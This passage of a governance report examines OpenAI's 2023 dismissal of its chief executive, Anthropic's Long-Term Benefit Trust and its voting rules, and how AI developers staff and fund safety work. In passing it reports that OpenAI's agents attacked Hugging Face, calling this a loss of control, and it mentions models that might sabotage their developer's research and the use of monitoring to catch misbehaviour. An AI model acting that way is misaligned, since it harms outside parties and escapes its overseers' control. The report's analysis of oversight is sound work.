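| The board gave no evidence | Required an inquiry and a written explanation to staff | Make weak evidence convincing |

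A charter could therefore have made the directors better informed and better prepared, but most of their opponents' bargaining power came from outside the charter. A contract with Microsoft might have helped more. It could have required Microsoft to keep supplying computing power for six months after any change of chief executive, and perhaps not to hire OpenAI's staff as a group, although competition law may limit no-hire promises.

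OpenAI's reorganisation in 2025 didn't remove this weakness, because the staff can still walk out.

### Was the dismissal about safety?

Some evidence supports the view that financial pressure overrode a safety check. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the release of GPT-4 in India as one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board can't accept a chief executive who skips a safety review and misleads others about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. But Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer and had asked him to assume that Altman had done both.

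After interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents, WilmerHale's lawyers concluded instead that the board had removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary. They found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". In her evidence, Murati likewise called her own concerns about Altman "completely management related", and said she had wanted him to remain chief executive.

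The review is useful but not conclusive. OpenAI never published the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back, although Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. According to the summary, the directors' public statement accurately gave their reasons for dismissing Altman. That confirms what they believed but doesn't settle whether Altman had misled them.

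Altman told the court that he "was not trying to deceive the board", and when Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses who had accused him of lying or misleading people, he disagreed with them, according to The Mendocino Voice. No court has decided who was right. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, without ruling on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

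A chief executive's candour matters for safety because directors who learn about safety problems mainly from him can't oversee safety if he misleads them, whatever he misleads them about. But nobody on the board was trying to stop a particular model that weekend. We can therefore learn a good deal from the episode about how hard it is to dismiss a popular chief executive, but little about how a veto over a release would fare.

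A better-run removal would probably have had more support on the Friday, but it might still have failed. Murati and Sutskever had supplied the evidence, yet both backed Altman's return within three days. Murati feared that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". If the people who knew the case best could change sides for that reason, a fuller public statement might not have kept the support of the other 750 employees.

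### Safety powers under the new board

The nonprofit board kept its right to dismiss the chief executive, but three of the four directors who had used it left. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". In March 2024 Altman returned to the board along with three more new directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, who had all held senior posts at large organisations.

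When Sutskever left the board, it also lost a director who had seen the company's research at first hand and was willing to criticise Altman to the other directors. From March 2024 Altman was the only OpenAI executive on the board. That year OpenAI disbanded two teams that worked on the risks of advanced AI, including Campbell's.

On paper, the new board had more specific safety powers than the old one. The first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, let the board reverse management's decisions on releases. In March 2024 the company added an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The earlier directors had relied on screenshots from a single executive, and a hotline could have given them another source. In May 2024 the board created the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. In September the board removed him from the committee, made Zico Kolter chair and gave the committee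 the power to delay releases.

Delaying a release is also much easier than dismissing a chief executive. A committee can hold back one model for three weeks without forcing anyone to choose between the board and the chief executive. That may partly explain why the committee's requests for delay met no resistance, while the dismissal brought the company close to collapse.

### Preparing a removal

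A board considering dismissing its chief executive should first hire its own lawyer, because the company's lawyers work with him every day and may be witnesses. At OpenAI, the people whose views Altman had allegedly misreported included Jason Kwon, the company's former general counsel. The board's lawyer should also advise on what the directors can publish, because evidence they can't show anyone won't persuade the staff.

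The directors then need a documented case. An investigator could probably have interviewed the people named in Sutskever's memo within two weeks, and could have checked the records for whether GPT-4 Turbo had been reviewed. Sutskever now says that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

The chief executive should have a chance to answer, but not at the beginning. Sutskever's fear that Altman would shut the discussions down was reasonable, given that the two had recently talked about removing Toner from the board. The directors can first collect the documents and interview most of the witnesses, then present the allegations and put the chief executive on paid leave while he responds. He could still telephone employees, but leave is easier to defend than a dismissal and easier to reverse if he has good answers.

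The successor has to know the reasons for the removal and agree beforehand to defend it in public. OpenAI's directors said they expected a "seamless transition" under Murati. According to Toner, Murati would serve only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, but she didn't see that this depended on her own support. Toner added that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced the board. A candidate who won't tell colleagues such things is the wrong choice. The board should find this out before it votes, and it should have a second candidate.

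Talking to key staff and funders in advance risks a leak. If ten people each have a 5 percent chance of leaking the plan, the chance that all of them keep it secret is about 60 percent. With three people it is 86 percent. The board should therefore speak to two or three senior researchers whose departure would lead many others to leave, and only once its case for removal is complete.

A funder is harder to approach because it may side with the chief executive. Telling Nadella a week ahead might have given Altman a week to organise. At little risk, the board could have called Nadella an hour before the announcement, explained the decision clearly and asked him to keep the computing power running. Any promise by a funder not to hire the developer's staff has to be in the contract long before a dispute.

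The communication plan should cover the first day in detail. Employees will ask what exactly the chief executive did, whether their jobs are safe, and whether the share sale will go ahead. The directors and the new chief executive should answer these questions in person within hours, before the dismissed chief executive does. If some evidence must stay confidential, an outside investigator whom the staff respect could read it and confirm that it supports the decision.

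Finally, the directors should agree on what they will accept if the removal fails. OpenAI's board got some concessions: D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman was off the board for more than three months, and there was a review. It might have got more, such as a director chosen for expertise in AI safety or publication of the full review, if it had asked on Saturday, before most of the staff threatened to leave.

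## Letting an outside trust elect the directors: Anthropic

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had left OpenAI well before its directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The weekend of the dismissal, Anthropic's investors and customers kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. That answer was easier to give then because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that was to choose most of Anthropic's directors, had only begun to receive that power. The Trust can now elect and remove four of the seven directors, and a board majority can dismiss a chief executive.

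### How the trust works

An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue the trustees for mismanaging it. Anthropic's is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees serve a stated aim rather than particular people. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the arrangement, which the three helped design as the company's outside lawyers. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic combine profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects.

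The trust agreement's enforcement clause lets the company enforce the terms, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Anthropic could therefore sue trustees who broke the rules, but the clause gives no such right to a member of the public who thought the trustees were too lenient with the company. At OpenAI, an attorney general can act for the public.

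The trustees' main power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which Anthropic created when it closed its third large funding round in 2023. The stock lets them elect and remove certain directors but gives them no claim on profits. At first they could choose one of the five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised them a majority within four years in any case. It increased their power gradually because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental design and thought a young company often works best with few people to satisfy.

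The trust has five voting seats. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have chosen new trustees. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, but don't need their consent. Trustees serve one-year terms. They receive no shares but earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026).

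Anthropic must tell the trustees in advance about certain board actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its lawyers' account lists those actions. They presumably include a merger but probably not an ordinary model release. Advance notice gives the trustees time to object, but the board can go ahead anyway.

The trustees' right to information looks more useful. Morley and colleagues describe a broad power to request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit. If trustees know there is something to ask for, they could use this power to request a model's raw test results and an engineer's help in reading them, without waiting for executives to take the matter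 to the board.

### Choosing directors without a veto over models

Class T stock gives the trustees no vote on whether Anthropic trains, uses or releases a model. They also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires their approval for a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, but the board can amend the policy after consulting them.

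Suppose the Monday release from the earlier example were Anthropic's, and a trustee learned on Wednesday that the safety team wanted three more weeks. She could ask for the test results and urge the directors to wait. If they refused, the trustees could replace up to four of them, though they might need to replace only two if the other two already favoured a delay. But they would have to find people willing to join the board during a dispute and vote against the chief executive by the weekend. Unless the trustees already had candidates waiting, customers would probably be using the model before the new directors met.

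The trust is better suited to slower problems. If directors let executives rush several releases in a year, the trustees could refuse to re-elect those directors, and knowing this might make the directors more careful. Anthropic described a similar role in 2023. It said it didn't expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions, but to make sure, for example, that the company's leaders had reason to examine future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market above everything else.

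Trustees also often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, according to Weinberg and Pau. This advice may be their greatest source of influence, since executives have reason to listen to people who can replace most of the board. It is also the hardest to judge from outside, because outsiders can't tell whether the company was careful because of private advice or decided to be careful on its own.

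### The directors it has chosen

The trustees have had the right to elect a majority of the board since November 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which relies on an automated check of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. They seem to have filled the seats more slowly than this right allowed. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave Jay Kreps, a software executive, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, as examples of directors the trust had appointed. Kreps has since left the board.

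Four trust-elected directors can outvote the other three, but if one of the four resigns, the board may split three against three until the trustees choose a successor. The trustees should therefore keep a short list of people who have already agreed to serve.

Hastings is now the lead independent director. The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Narasimhan's experience in a regulated industry is valuable because drug companies routinely delay products to gather safety evidence. But neither man is an AI researcher, so the committee will need technical advice from people who don't report to the executives it is checking.

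Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement to have an independent committee for nominating directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The trustees still have the final choice of their four directors, but if they rely on that committee for names, Amodei will help select the people who oversee her.

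### When trustees choose their own successors

The trust lost four of its five original members in about three years. In January 2026, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson left, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined. Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. This reduced the trust to three members, including chair Neil Buddy Shah and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. A fourth had joined by October.

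Because the trustees choose new members themselves, investors can't fill the trust with allies. But this also gives a lot of influence to whoever is serving when seats fall vacant. If the trustees decide by simple majority, then when only three remained, any two of them could have filled both empty seats, so that they and their choices held four of the five. Two people could have shaped the body that elects most of Anthropic's board without changing any rules.

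The one-year terms add to this. Morley and colleagues explain that short terms make trustees face frequent re-evaluation by the other trustees, which is a sensible way to remove someone who does no work. But a trustee who keeps objecting could also lose her seat within a year, without anyone having to dismiss her or give a reason. A salary of several hundred thousand dollars gives her another motive not to annoy the others. Longer, non-renewable terms would protect her better.

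Cuéllar's move raises a separate problem, which is that a trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a personal interest in staying on good terms with its executives. There is no public evidence that this affected anything Cuéllar did during his seven months as a trustee, and Anthropic had good reason to want someone with his experience. The trust could still bar members from working for the company for two years after they leave, which would deter a few candidates but make the trustees' independence easier to believe.

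Turnover can also change the trust's expertise. The trust lost an AI safety researcher when Christiano left, and Anthropic still lists AI safety first among the expertise it wants in trustees. Mowshowitz thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees with experience of central banking or global health may be excellent judges of a chief executive, but they would struggle to find gaps in a report on whether a model might sabotage its developer's research. At least one seat should be reserved for someone who can find such gaps.

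### Who could rewrite the trust

Anthropic's lawyers built in three ways to change the trust or its powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees. Anthropic called this route a "failsafe" but didn't publish the percentages required in 2023.

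This left critics with a serious argument that the trust might be powerless. If a few large investors could abolish it, the trustees might avoid any decision those investors disliked. The investors could then constrain the trust without abolishing it, and outsiders would see only that the trust never disagreed with the company.

Morley and colleagues argue that the failsafe protects stockholders against the trustees' actions and allows flexibility while the design is new. The required supermajority grows over time, so that the trust becomes harder to change as the technology becomes more powerful. They have a good point about the trustees, since five people who choose their own colleagues could make serious mistakes, and somebody should be able to correct them. But it is hard to decide who should have that power, because it shouldn't be the people the trust is meant to restrain.

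Some of the voting thresholds later became known. According to Longterm Wiki, one route required 75 percent of the voting power, not counting the trust's own shares or non-voting preferred stock, until the figure rose to 85 percent in November 2025. Before the increase, another route relied on majorities of founders and preferred stockholders. The wiki describes the 85 percent vote as one "option", so an easier alternative may remain.

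A hypothetical company with 100 shares can show what 85 percent means. The founders hold 13 shares, which is close to their real proportion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists founder holdings that add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options, out of roughly 13 billion outstanding. Amazon holds 12 shares because it has capped its real stake at 12 percent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The other holdings are invented, with 14 shares for Google, 17 for employees and 44 for other investors.

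| Holder | Share of the vote if all shares count | Share of the vote if Amazon's and Google's don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 13% | 17.6% |
| Employees | 17% | 23.0% |
| Amazon | 12% | None |
| Google | 14% | None |
| Other investors | 44% | 59.5% |
| Everyone except the founders | 87% | 82.4% |

Any shareholder or group with more than 15 percent can block a change to the trust. If all shares count, the employees could block one by voting together, and so could Amazon and Google, but the founders could not. The other shareholders could therefore rewrite the trust against the founders' wishes if they all agreed.

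If Amazon's and Google's shares don't count, raising the threshold from 75 to 85 percent would have given the founders a veto over changes to the trust, as well as making the trust more secure. Under the old rule, everyone else could have outvoted them.

The balance of votes could shift again without an amendment, because Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares, known as Class N, generally become voting stock when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. If both companies sold all of these shares, the founders' share of the vote in the example would fall from 17.6 to 13 percent, and they would lose their power to block.

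Getting 85 percent is also harder than it sounds if the rule counts all voting power, not just votes cast, because every stockholder who ignores the ballot in effect votes no. If holders of a tenth of the voting power didn't vote, supporters would need 94 percent of the rest. Outside investors would find this very hard at a company with many small shareholders.

### What the stock market listing changed

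Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing on 1 June 2026 and published its prospectus on 26 October. It priced the shares at $83 on 18 November, above the range it had announced eight days earlier, and trading began the next day. By the end of the first day of trading, Anthropic was worth around $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times.

Before the listing, outside investors looked like the main threat to the trust. In June, Gioino (2026) relayed that worry from Harvard Law in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Anthropic has since made an investor veto much less likely by giving its founders a special Class F share. The share keeps its 50.1 percent of the general vote even if the company issues more stock, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Anthropic warns investors that its structure could hinder an unwanted takeover or an attempt by stockholders to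 remove directors, UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports.

The seven founders decide together how to vote the share, with one vote each. Any four can direct it on most questions, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, but some decisions need a larger majority. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore can't direct it alone. The founders can use the share to elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

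Unlike the trustees, each founder has a large financial stake, with ordinary shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the founders have pledged to give 80 percent of their equity to charity. That would still leave each of them with about $4 billion. They may also keep the votes on shares they give away. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

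The more important change is in who can overrule the trust. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can do so together, the 85 percent rule can't have survived unchanged. In the example, they would have only about 70 percent of the votes, with Amazon's and Google's shares left out and the new founders' share included.

Anthropic has also created Class E stock for employees other than the founders. It carries no economic rights and gives holders a vote only "on certain limited matters", presumably including changes to the trust. If so, employees would keep a say over the trust even after selling their ordinary shares. Some could sell up to a tenth of those shares on the first day of trading.

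Giving employees this power is well justified because they know more about the company than outside investors do, and many joined because of its mission. If the founders wanted to abolish the trust to release a dangerous model, the employees could refuse to help. The trust would then be safer than under a rule that let investors remove it.

OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same. If the trustees replaced four directors and the new board dismissed Dario Amodei, employees could vote with the founders to take away the trust's powers, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's staff did. Anthropic's trustees are therefore better protected against investors than in a confrontation with founders who have the staff's support.

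A designer could keep the employees' vote but delay its effect. Any change to the trust would take effect only after six months and wouldn't affect directors whom the trustees had already elected. Both sides would have time to publish their evidence, and the board would stay in place during the dispute that prompted the change.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once too few of them remain and the transition period ends, the company will buy back their special share for nothing. Ordinary stockholders will then elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to KSL, the board will also divide into three groups, with directors serving three-year terms. Companies once commonly used such terms to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace every director at a single election.

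The trust will be strongest then, with a majority of the board and no founders' share to counterbalance it. By that time its members may be several generations removed from the ones Anthropic chose in 2023, so the quality of each new appointment matters now, even while the founders are still in charge.

The trust could disappear, or its share could pass to someone who didn't care about the mission. Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose, but enforcement would then depend on stockholders. They can sue if they own 2 percent of the stock or $2 million worth, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, and investors can join together to reach that amount. At the offer price, $2 million was about 24,100 shares. Winning would be harder than finding enough shareholders. Anthropic says its directors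 are protected from liability if they make informed, disinterested decisions that take account of investors, the mission and the people affected. Delaware's courts have decided very few cases about how such companies must balance the three.

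## Keeping safety work staffed and funded when leaders leave

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee cannot test models themselves, so they depend on safety staff for evidence. Executives decide who those staff are, whom they report to and how much computing power they get.

When the head of a safety team leaves, the company can end the work, give it to other teams, or keep the team together under a different boss. Journalists often call all three "disbanding", although the effects differ.

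| Team or post | What prompted the change | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment, May 2024 | Both leaders left | Team ended; about 25 people moved elsewhere in the company |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Its head resigned | Team ended; part of the work moved to the chief economist |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment, early 2026 | Its leader took a new post | Team ended; seven people moved to other teams |
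| OpenAI, safety systems, July 2026 | Its head left | Work continued under a new vice-president of research and safety |
| OpenAI, Preparedness, July 2026 | Reorganisation | Work continued, split by subject; OpenAI denies that the team ended |
| Meta, Responsible AI, November 2023 | Reorganisation | Team ended; most people moved to generative AI products |
| Google, Responsible Innovation, January 2024 | Its head left | Team split; members moved to trust and safety |
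| xAI, product safety, about the end of 2025 | Its head and two colleagues left | Unclear |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer, October 2024 | Handover between founders | Post continued with a new holder |

### Five changes at OpenAI

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other in May 2024. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), OpenAI then told the remaining staff that it was reassigning them. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

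OpenAI said it was folding the researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that argument seriously but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who sit beside the people building a model may spot its problems sooner and get them fixed more easily. But their manager can move them to product work in a busy month without closing a team, and outsiders won't notice.

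In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that April, estimated that the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16 (Fortune, 2024). Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI and his estimate isn't an official count, but the article also names eight researchers who had left.

The AGI Readiness team ended two months later, when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned and wrote that no developer was ready for AGI. According to Fortune (2024), part of the team's work went to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage didn't specify where the other staff would go. An economist is an unusual choice to assess whether his own employer is ready for a dangerous model, so some of the team's original purpose may have been lost.

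Disbanding OpenAI's Mission Alignment team probably affected safety testing less. OpenAI created the team to promote its stated mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned from that post in July 2026, a few days before news broke that the head of safety systems was also leaving, as Gizmodo noted.

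Johannes Heidecke had been OpenAI's head of safety for two years before leaving. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the research chief, Mark Chen, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within days of the announcement.

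The new reporting line may have weakened the three vetoes over training runs that OpenAI proposed in September. If Jain still reported to Glaese, and Glaese held the research veto, one veto-holder would have managed another. Jain could still have refused a run, but only by refusing her own manager, so the two vetoes would have been less independent than they appeared.

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said it had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both accounts describe the same arrangement, in which senior staff handle each subject from within existing teams. They differ on whether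 that still counts as a Preparedness team.

Whether anyone still looks at all the risks together matters more than the name. The Hugging Face attack was both a cybersecurity problem and a loss of control, and a specialist in either subject could have assumed that the other was dealing with it. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could each bring the findings together, but Jain also had to run the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

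Two heads of Preparedness had already left the role. Aleksander Madry led the team from 2023 until OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning in mid-2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left for healthcare work by April 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson said then that the company had spread preparedness work across several teams and brought safety governance together under the SAG, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

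OpenAI can also win people back. Madry, who left in May 2026, returned in October to work on safety with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Pachocki had asked him to come back and help with questions about the pace of progress. His return strengthens the company's expertise, but it depended on one senior executive wanting him there. Earlier in October, David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports published with major releases, resigned and described OpenAI's culture as broken.

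### Other developers

The Verge's *Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team* (2023) reports that Meta moved most of the team to its generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. As at OpenAI, the staff were closer to the models but no longer had a manager whose main job was responsible AI.

The nearest well-documented case to Google DeepMind comes from elsewhere in Google. WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024) reports that Google restructured its Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI principles, after the team's head left. A trust and safety department can reasonably handle such reviews, but it also has to deal with abuse of products already on sale, which can easily crowd out questions about products that don't exist yet.

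CNN reported in January 2026 that three people working on safety at xAI had recently left, including Vincent Stark, the head of product safety. There is no clear public account of who took over their work. Elon Musk later argued that safety should be everyone's job and not a separate department's. He has a point that engineers shouldn't leave safety to somebody else, but a board that wants to see test results has to know whom to ask.

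Anthropic managed the clearest handover. In October 2024 it announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would succeed Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer. The post kept its duties, and people outside the company knew who held it. The handover was easy because both men are co-founders. Someone hired from outside to do the same job would not have the same standing with the chief executive.

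### What 20 percent of OpenAI's compute meant

OpenAI had tried to protect the Superalignment team's work with a public promise of computing power, or compute. In the summary of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, the pledge is "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Because OpenAI pledged this compute to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI and expected many teams to contribute, it could argue that compute used by other teams counted towards the total.

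The words "to date" limit the amount to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The South China Morning Post left them out and reported a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if it includes future chips too.

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's fleet of chips grows 2.5-fold each year. After four years it would be 39 times its original size, and a fifth of the original fleet would be about 0.5 percent of the new one. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year.

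| Reading of the pledge | Share of the fleet at the start | Share of the fleet after four years | Share of all compute used over the four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 fleet, each year | 20% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 5% of the 2023 fleet, each year | 5% | 0.13% | 0.5% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A reader who missed "to date" would expect about ten times as much compute as the first reading provides, and about 40 times as much as the second. On the first reading, OpenAI's promise was still generous by 2023 standards, but it would have become a small part of the company's budget well before it expired.

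Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent even of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the growth of the fleet can't explain the shortfall. The team got its chips through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When it asked for extra capacity between budgets, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions.

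Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and none of the sources claimed that OpenAI had kept the promise. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike in public. In the passages Kahn quotes, they thanked him and promised to keep "elevating our safety work" and to put more emphasis on testing models under development, but didn't mention the 20 percent.

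OpenAI's best defence would have been that the four years weren't over. If the promise allowed it to leave most of the compute until the fourth year, it couldn't have broken the promise by May 2024, however little it had provided. The promise's worst flaw was that it set no schedule, so nobody could show a breach before July 2027, three years after OpenAI disbanded the team.

Five of the sources said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped working at OpenAI. He had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share, so if they are right, the team's compute depended on his standing with the chief executive. Another source disagreed and said the problems had existed from the start, which would mean that even a co-founder and chief scientist in good standing couldn't get the company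 to keep a public promise.

### Three ways to pay for safety

A ring-fenced budget is money, staff or compute that people can spend only on a named purpose and that project managers can't reallocate. OpenAI's pledge wasn't ring-fenced, because executives could refuse each request. To protect safety work better, a company can reserve a fixed amount, reserve a share of its total compute, or charge each project for its own safety work.

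A fixed amount of compute, such as 5,000 chips, is the easiest to check, because a director needs no technical knowledge to ask whether the safety team has it. But at the growth rate assumed above, the team's share of the developer's chips halves every nine months. A fixed amount therefore works better for tasks that need about the same compute each time, such as running an agreed set of tests on each new model, than for research that needs experiments on the largest models.

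Reserving a share of total compute avoids this erosion, but the company has to define both the total and what counts as safety work. Otherwise, it could reach 10 percent by relabelling work that makes its chatbot more polite. The total should be the chip-hours the company used in the last quarter, including on rented chips, and someone outside the research department should decide what qualifies as safety. A share can also waste compute, since a company with twice as many chips doesn't necessarily need twice as much safety research.

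OpenAI's token-by-token monitoring, which has an overhead of roughly 20 percent, is an example of the third method. According to Constantin, OpenAI applies it to training runs and, since 7 August 2026, whenever Astra runs with access to tools. The overhead is charged to the training run or product being monitored, so no safety researcher has to request the chips.

An overhead of 20 percent normally means 20 units of monitoring on top of every 100 units of other work, which is a sixth of the total, not a fifth of the machine as Constantin describes it. If monitored jobs took up 30 percent of OpenAI's fleet, including the monitoring itself, monitoring would use 5 percent of the fleet, ten times the share that the Superalignment pledge comes to after four years.

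The two figures cover different kinds of work, though. Monitoring can catch a model misbehaving today, but it doesn't help researchers work out how to control a much more capable model in three years. Safety staff also can't move the compute used for monitoring to a test they consider more urgent.

Such a charge is likely to survive a change of leadership, because the monitoring continues unless someone changes the rule. But it also gives project managers a reason to want less monitoring. If they cut the overhead from 20 percent to 10 percent, they could run about 9 percent more training on the same chips. The head of safety should therefore set the monitoring standard and check that projects meet it, even though the monitoring comes out of the projects' budgets.

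Another weakness of a charge on projects is that it raises nothing during a pause. When OpenAI halted training in August and September, its safety staff presumably needed more compute than usual to find out what had gone wrong. A company should therefore charge projects for monitoring and reserve a separate share of compute for independent tests and long-term research, with a fixed minimum for periods when training stops. Each quarter, the board's safety committee should see how much of the reserved compute the safety team received, who refused any requests, and why. The committee also needs a budget for its own staff, which OpenAI's committee seems to lack.

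### What banks learned about risk officers

The best evidence that a safety officer's standing matters comes from banking. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied more than 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. The index includes whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

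Banks that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, a lower risk of extreme losses, and better profits and share returns. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets the next. A developer that placed its head of safety two levels below the chief executive would score badly on an index like this, regardless of the size of the safety team.

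The study can't prove that powerful risk officers made the banks safer. Cautious directors might have both paid their risk officer well and avoided dangerous mortgages, so the officer's status may mainly have been a sign of the directors' caution. The index combines several features, so it doesn't show which one a company should copy first. It also doesn't test the protections that matter most after a resignation, such as a rule against dismissal without the board's consent.

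A bank's risk officer can estimate losses from decades of loan data, and government supervisors check her work. A head of safety at an AI developer has to judge dangers that may never have happened before, with much weaker outside supervision. This probably makes her standing inside the company more important than a risk officer's, but the banking data can't confirm it.

### Protecting the post

The board's independent directors should have to consent before anyone dismisses the head of safety. The rule should also cover demotion, a new reporting line and any large cut in her staff or compute, because executives could otherwise reorganise her department until she resigns. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this to Heidecke, but the rule would have made Chen explain to the directors why safety should report to a vice-president who also ran research.

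A consent requirement must not prevent a company from acting quickly against a leak. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, and said it had not dismissed them "for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this, saying that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled and that they had warned colleagues about new model designs that would be harder to understand or control.

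Outsiders can't tell who is right, partly because the evidence concerns secret designs, but directors could read it. Executives should be able to suspend a head of safety's access at once, with her deputy taking over while the independent directors decide the case within two weeks. A board vote on every researcher's dismissal would be excessive, but the safety committee should review the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised a safety concern, and the company should give that person its reasons in writing.

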